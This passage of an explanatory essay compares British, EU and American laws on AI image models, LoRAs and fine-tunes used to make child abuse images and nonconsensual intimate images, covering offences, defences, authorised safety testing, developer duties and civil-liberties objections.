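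A developer can fix old mistakes without binding existing users to new prohibitions. It could let people choose between the list of prohibited uses they originally accepted and the latest one. It could also apply new bans only to new models, which is roughly what happened with SDXL, though only by accident of its older licence. If the developer urgently needs to add a ban, it could limit later additions to uses that seriously harm other people. That rule would cover websites that make fake nude images of schoolgirls, but not sexual drawings of invented adults.

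An advocate who accepts Stability AI's current arrangement accepts the usual exceptions and also agrees that the company may decide later what the exceptions are, leaving users to find out by rereading a web page. This is hard to reconcile with Hartford's complaint that OpenAI's values had ended up in models on other people's computers. Enforcement is so weak that he could ignore the new terms at home, but a publisher would probably ask the illustrator which model she had used, so the older SDXL is the safer choice for her.

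## Laws in Britain, the EU and the United States on models that make abuse images

Someone who breaks a model's licence at home risks little, because the developer would first have to find out. Criminal law applies whether or not the person agreed to it, and the police can search a computer. Britain, the European Union and the United States have all passed laws on AI-made sexual images since 2025, but the laws cover different conduct. Britain punishes people who deal in models made to produce such images, the EU restricts the AI systems that businesses may supply, and America's Take It Down Act punishes people who publish the images.

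### Britain: a model's purpose

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies to any "thing" that someone has made or adapted for creating child abuse images. The word includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers a complete model, a LoRA and a website that generates pictures. Making, possessing or supplying such a thing carries up to five years in prison.

The offence depends on a model's purpose, not its abilities. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce abuse images, but Runway didn't make it for that. A different part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, on testing, lets the government authorise people to investigate whether someone made a technology to produce illegal material and to test whether anyone could use it that way. Only the first question matters for guilt under section 72.

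The UK government's factsheet on the new offences, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that section 72 "will not criminalise AI developers". The section targets offenders who train ordinary models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and who sometimes sell the results. The Act contains no exemption for developers. Its wording about purpose protects them, so a company that built a model to make abuse images would still be guilty.

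People accused of possessing or supplying such a model have a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect, but they must prove this themselves. Someone who downloaded a file called "Test model" might be able to, but not if they had followed a link from a page describing what it draws. There is also a defence for people who received the file without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence is open to the maker, who presumably knows what the model is for.

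A model hub commits no offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. Hugging Face therefore doesn't have to inspect three million models, but it can't ignore a report about one of them. A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, covers people who run or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse.

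Section 72 had not come into force by late August 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister must make regulations to bring it into force in England and Wales, while the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department decide when their own versions start. The same conduct could therefore become a crime in one part of the United Kingdom before another.

Even once it is in force, the offence won't cover many of the models that offenders use, such as those that other people fine-tuned only to make adult pornography. Making abuse images with these models is already illegal, but section 72 wouldn't help the police remove the models.

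### LoRAs of real adults

England and Wales have a second offence, for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. It covers making, adapting and supplying such a tool but not possessing one, so someone who only keeps a LoRA of an actress on their computer doesn't commit this offence. Using the LoRA to create an intimate image of her without her consent is a separate crime.

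The test of purpose is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the maker or supplier meant the tool for intimate images. This makes it harder for makers to escape the law by describing a tool as harmless. A reasonable person might see nothing wrong with a LoRA of an actress posted with clothed sample pictures on a site for film fans. But if the same person also advertised the file in a forum for fake pornography, that would suggest it was meant for intimate images. Moderators at Hugging Face seldom know such circumstances, but a court could hear evidence about them.

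Consent matters to the offence only as part of a defence, under which the accused must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people making intimate images without consent. An adult performer who trains a LoRA on images of herself and sells it to fans would have to prove that defence. She probably could, since the LoRA generates images only of her and she agreed to it.

### Permission to test

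A developer may have to commit a crime to test whether a model can produce abuse images. Lord Hanson, then a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that existing law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they couldn't check whether their safeguards worked. His amendments extended the planned permission for testing, which already covered child abuse images, to extreme pornography, nonconsensual intimate images and advice on grooming children.

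The resulting power took effect on 29 June 2026, but no tester is protected until the government has made regulations that create the defence and then authorised that tester. The government may also attach conditions and charge fees.

A useful test of an open model would also include fine-tuning, because an offender would fine-tune it. The list of offences that the defence can cover includes section 72, so an authorised tester could adapt a model to see how easily it learns to produce abuse images. The list omits section 99, so a tester who did the same for fake intimate images of adults would have to rely on that section's own defences, unless the government uses its power to add section 99 to the list.

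### The EU: reasonable safety measures

The EU added its ban to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, but the ban applies only from 2 December 2026. The European Commission hadn't proposed the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces it to the negotiating positions that the member states and the European Parliament took in spring 2026.

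PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes three prohibitions in the agreement. A business may not market an AI system for creating child abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also may not market a system without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent this. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, may not use them to create such material.

The requirement for safety measures is the main difference from Britain, because it can make a company liable for a general model not intended for abuse. Two law firm publications, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, agree that the ban extends beyond systems built to make abuse images. However, the negotiators had wanted the ban "framed narrowly" so that it wouldn't cover harmless systems, according to an April note by the Council of the EU (2026).

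Parts of the final wording are narrow. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the ban on intimate material covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person, so it doesn't apply to the illustrator's invented adults. Cuatrecasas adds that altering existing material counts as manipulation only if it exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity shown. The ban therefore doesn't cover a photo editor that sharpens a nude portrait. National law can also recognise that some people have a right to handle child abuse material.

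The ban's requirements are less clear for someone who publishes only weights. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other parts, such as an interface, and the ban covers systems. A developer that offers a website or an app along with the weights clearly supplies a system, as does a hub that lets visitors generate images in their browser. A developer that uploads only weights can argue that it doesn't supply a system and that the duty falls on whoever builds a product from them. A regulator might reply that weights published with working code are effectively a system.

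The Act's exemption for open-source AI doesn't cover prohibited practices. A company that supplies a banned system, even for free, risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If the duty applies to weights, separate filters are a weak way to meet it because users can delete them, whereas the effects of filtering the training data would at least remain after the model is downloaded. A rule meant to be neutral between open and closed models could therefore push open-weight developers towards the kind of limit that deprives users of the largest amount of lawful material. Developers could also test how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a safeguard and publish the result.

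Hobbyists are mostly outside the AI Act's ban. The Act defines marketing a system as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, and it doesn't count a person who uses AI for private purposes as a deployer. A teenager who makes a LoRA of a classmate and gives it to friends would be subject to national criminal law instead. A maker who earns money from LoRAs on Civitai is closer to a business, although it isn't clear that a LoRA alone counts as a system.

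### The United States: publishing the picture

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person online without their consent. This includes what the Act calls a digital forgery, a generated or altered picture that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a genuine one.

For a forgery of an adult, the prosecution must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The offence excludes pictures that are a matter of public concern, and the maximum sentence is two years. For pictures of minors, the prosecution must show that the publisher meant to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum sentence is three years.

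Since 19 May 2026, sites that mainly carry their users' content have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Britain's own 48-hour rule for reported intimate images, introduced in June 2026, also covers copies that are substantially the same.

The American Act doesn't restrict models. Making a fake picture without publishing it doesn't breach the Act, and neither does supplying the LoRA. A woman who finds a LoRA of herself on a hub can demand that the site remove the sexual sample images, but probably not the LoRA itself, because it isn't a picture.

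Older federal laws on child pornography cover some of what the Act leaves out. They ban pictures altered to show an identifiable child engaged in sexual conduct, even if nobody shares them. They also ban possession of real abuse images, so a person who has such images to train a model is already committing a crime. Federal law counts stored data that a computer can turn into a picture as a picture. A prosecutor might use that definition against a model that reliably reproduces a particular abuse photograph, but applying it to a whole image model would be hard to justify.

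The table applies the laws to three examples. The British column assumes that section 72 has come into force, and the American one covers only federal law.

| Example | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general image model | The user who makes illegal images, not the developer | A business that markets a system without reasonable safety measures; unclear for bare weights | The person who makes or publishes illegal images, not the developer |
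| A LoRA of a real adult | The maker and supplier, if a reasonable person would think it meant for intimate images | A business that offers it in a system meant for such images or without safeguards; rarely a hobbyist | The person who publishes the images, not the LoRA's maker |
| A fine-tune made to produce abuse images | The maker, supplier and anyone who knowingly has it | A business that markets a system built on it | The person who makes or shares illegal images; the maker too, if they trained it on real abuse images |

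The table covers hubs only indirectly. Civitai cited American and EU law when it banned models of real people, although the American law didn't require this and the EU had not yet agreed on its own ban.

### Drawings, stories and adults who look young

Nearly everyone accepts a ban on photographs of real children being abused. All three legal systems also ban realistic fakes of an identifiable child. They differ on images that involve no real child, and the difference is clearest in American constitutional law.

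The US Supreme Court ruled in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment's protection of speech doesn't cover sexual images of real children, mainly because making and circulating them harms the child. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on such images to those that only appear to show a minor. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that a computer-generated image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

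The government argued that such images could help offenders groom children or encourage them to commit abuse, and that realistic fakes would make it hard to prosecute people for real images. The Court found the link to later abuse too indirect. It also found the argument about prosecutions implausible, because if fakes were just as good, offenders would switch to them rather than risk using real children. It worried, too, that the ban would cover film versions of *Romeo and Juliet* in which adults play the teenage lovers.

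The argument about prosecutions is stronger now than in 2002, when hardly anyone could make a convincing fake. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote that the government might have good reason to regulate virtual images if technology ever made it impossible to enforce the law against real ones. Offenders with image models have also kept using pictures of real victims, instead of switching to fakes as the Court expected.

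Congress tried again in 2003, banning obscene pictures of minors in sexual situations, expressly including drawings and cartoons, even if the minor does not exist. Obscenity is a demanding standard in American law. The work as a whole must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, show sexual conduct in a way that offends local standards, and lack serious artistic, literary, political or scientific value.

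The Court also held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a person may possess obscene material in their own home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that ruling to dismiss a possession charge against a man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of invented children. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal.

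In England and Wales, it is a crime to make or possess a realistic generated image of a child being abused, and no victim or finding of obscenity is needed. It is also a crime to possess a pornographic and grossly offensive drawing of a child in certain sexual scenes. Section 72 covers models made for either kind of image, so a fine-tune designed only to draw cartoons of child abuse would be illegal to own. Scotland's new offence would not cover that fine-tune because it is limited to photographs and images that look like photographs.

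English law treats a drawn person as a child if that is the main impression the picture gives, whatever age the script states. If the illustrator's style makes adults look young, a caption giving their age as 25 may not help. An American court would consider the value of the comic as a whole, which gives her a better defence but a less predictable one, because it depends partly on local standards.

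Written fiction gets more protection than images in both countries. A novel that describes child abuse is lawful in the United States unless it is obscene, though a federal appeals court has upheld a conviction for obscene emails that contained only text. In England, possessing such a story is not in itself an offence. Section 72 concerns images, so it doesn't cover a language model fine-tuned to write such stories. But the Act extends an existing ban on advice about abusing children to cover advice on creating abuse images, which would include a guide to training a model for that purpose. Canada's definition of child pornography includes some written material. Prosecutors there charged the novelist Yvan Godbout over a scene in a horror story, and a Quebec judge acquitted him in 2020.

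The 2002 ruling protects American films in which adults look under age or pretend to be, unless the films are obscene. EU rules from 2011 let each member state decide whether to punish pornography in which an adult performer looks like a child. Britain's Parliament has voted to ban realistic pornography if a reasonable viewer would think that it showed real people and that one of them was under 16 or pretending to be. An obviously fanciful pretence doesn't count. This offence isn't in force either, but it could cover a photorealistic generated image with no performers.

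The same part of the Act bans realistic pornography that shows strangulation or sex between relatives, including adults who only pretend to be related. For realistic images, the limit on incest is similar to Civitai's. People who fear that restrictions spread can fairly cite this as an example, but Parliament acted openly and wrote definitions and defences into the law, and the ban does not cover drawings of invented adults.

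British and American law differ because they have different reasons for banning abuse images. American courts mostly require that a real child was harmed, while British law also accepts that an image may be bad enough to ban even if no child was harmed. An advocate of user control who says only that abuse material is off limits hasn't chosen between these reasons, and so hasn't settled whether the ban covers a fine-tuned model that draws only invented children.

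### What civil-liberties and open-source groups support

American civil-liberties groups criticized the Take It Down Act mostly for its removal rule, not for punishing people who publish intimate images. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, welcomed the new crime in 2025 but thought the removal rule was open to misuse and likely to fail victims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned that the removal rule covers more material than the crime does and has few safeguards against false complaints. Sites have only 48 hours to check a request, so they may delete whatever someone reports. Trump had told Congress that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

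These objections are about lawful pictures, including journalism and consensual pornography. They aren't a defence of fake nudes, and they would be just as strong if AI didn't exist.

Liability for tools is a separate dispute. EFF also opposed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed American law on digital copies of people's faces and voices, partly because it would make some toolmakers liable as well as the people who misuse their tools. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology were similarly wary of regulating the publication of open models. People who hold these views can support section 72 fairly easily, since it punishes those who build or keep a tool for abuse. The EU's duty to take reasonable safety measures is harder for them to accept, because a developer could break it without wanting anyone to misuse the model.

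Open-weight advocates worry partly about who can comply. A small group can't block requests or close accounts after it publishes weights, and if it can't tell what "reasonable" means, it may decide not to publish. Large companies can afford lawyers and tests, so a vague duty may leave users with fewer developers to choose from.

Supporters of the duty can answer that developers only have to take precautions against foreseeable but unintended harm, as makers of cars and medicines do, rather than build a model nobody can misuse. The comparison is strong for a developer that took no precautions, such as one that trained on unfiltered pornography alongside pictures of children and never tested the result. It is weaker when a developer filtered carefully and a stranger then undid the work with a LoRA. Regulators could address most of this concern by stating which precautions are enough.

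### Acting before there is a victim

Andreessen wanted to rely on criminal law to punish misuse, but punishment comes late for a victim of fake sexual images. By the time a girl learns that classmates have shared one, many people may have seen it. A site that removes it within 48 hours can't delete the copies on their phones, and a conviction months later doesn't undo the harm. Many victims never find out who made the picture, and some don't know it exists.

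The case for acting earlier led to Britain's testing measure, which DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced. In Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Kerry Smith, who runs the Internet Watch Foundation, said it could be a vital step towards making AI products "safe before they are released". Safety before release matters most for open weights, because a developer can't recall them. But the measure only permits testing, so a developer can still publish a model in Britain without checking whether it produces abuse images.

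Section 72 would let the police act before an offender has made any pictures, if they find the model first. They are likely to find it while searching the computer of someone they already suspect. The EU's duty applies earliest, when a business decides to release a system, so it could prevent abuse by people the police don't know about. It can do little about older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

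Opponents of liability for general models can accept all this and still object that a precaution built into a model affects every user, almost none of whom would ever make an abuse image. That objection is strongest against removing all sexual content from the training data, which would leave the illustrator unable to draw her comic. It is much weaker against testing a model before release or refusing to host a LoRA trained on a victim's photographs, because neither would restrict her.
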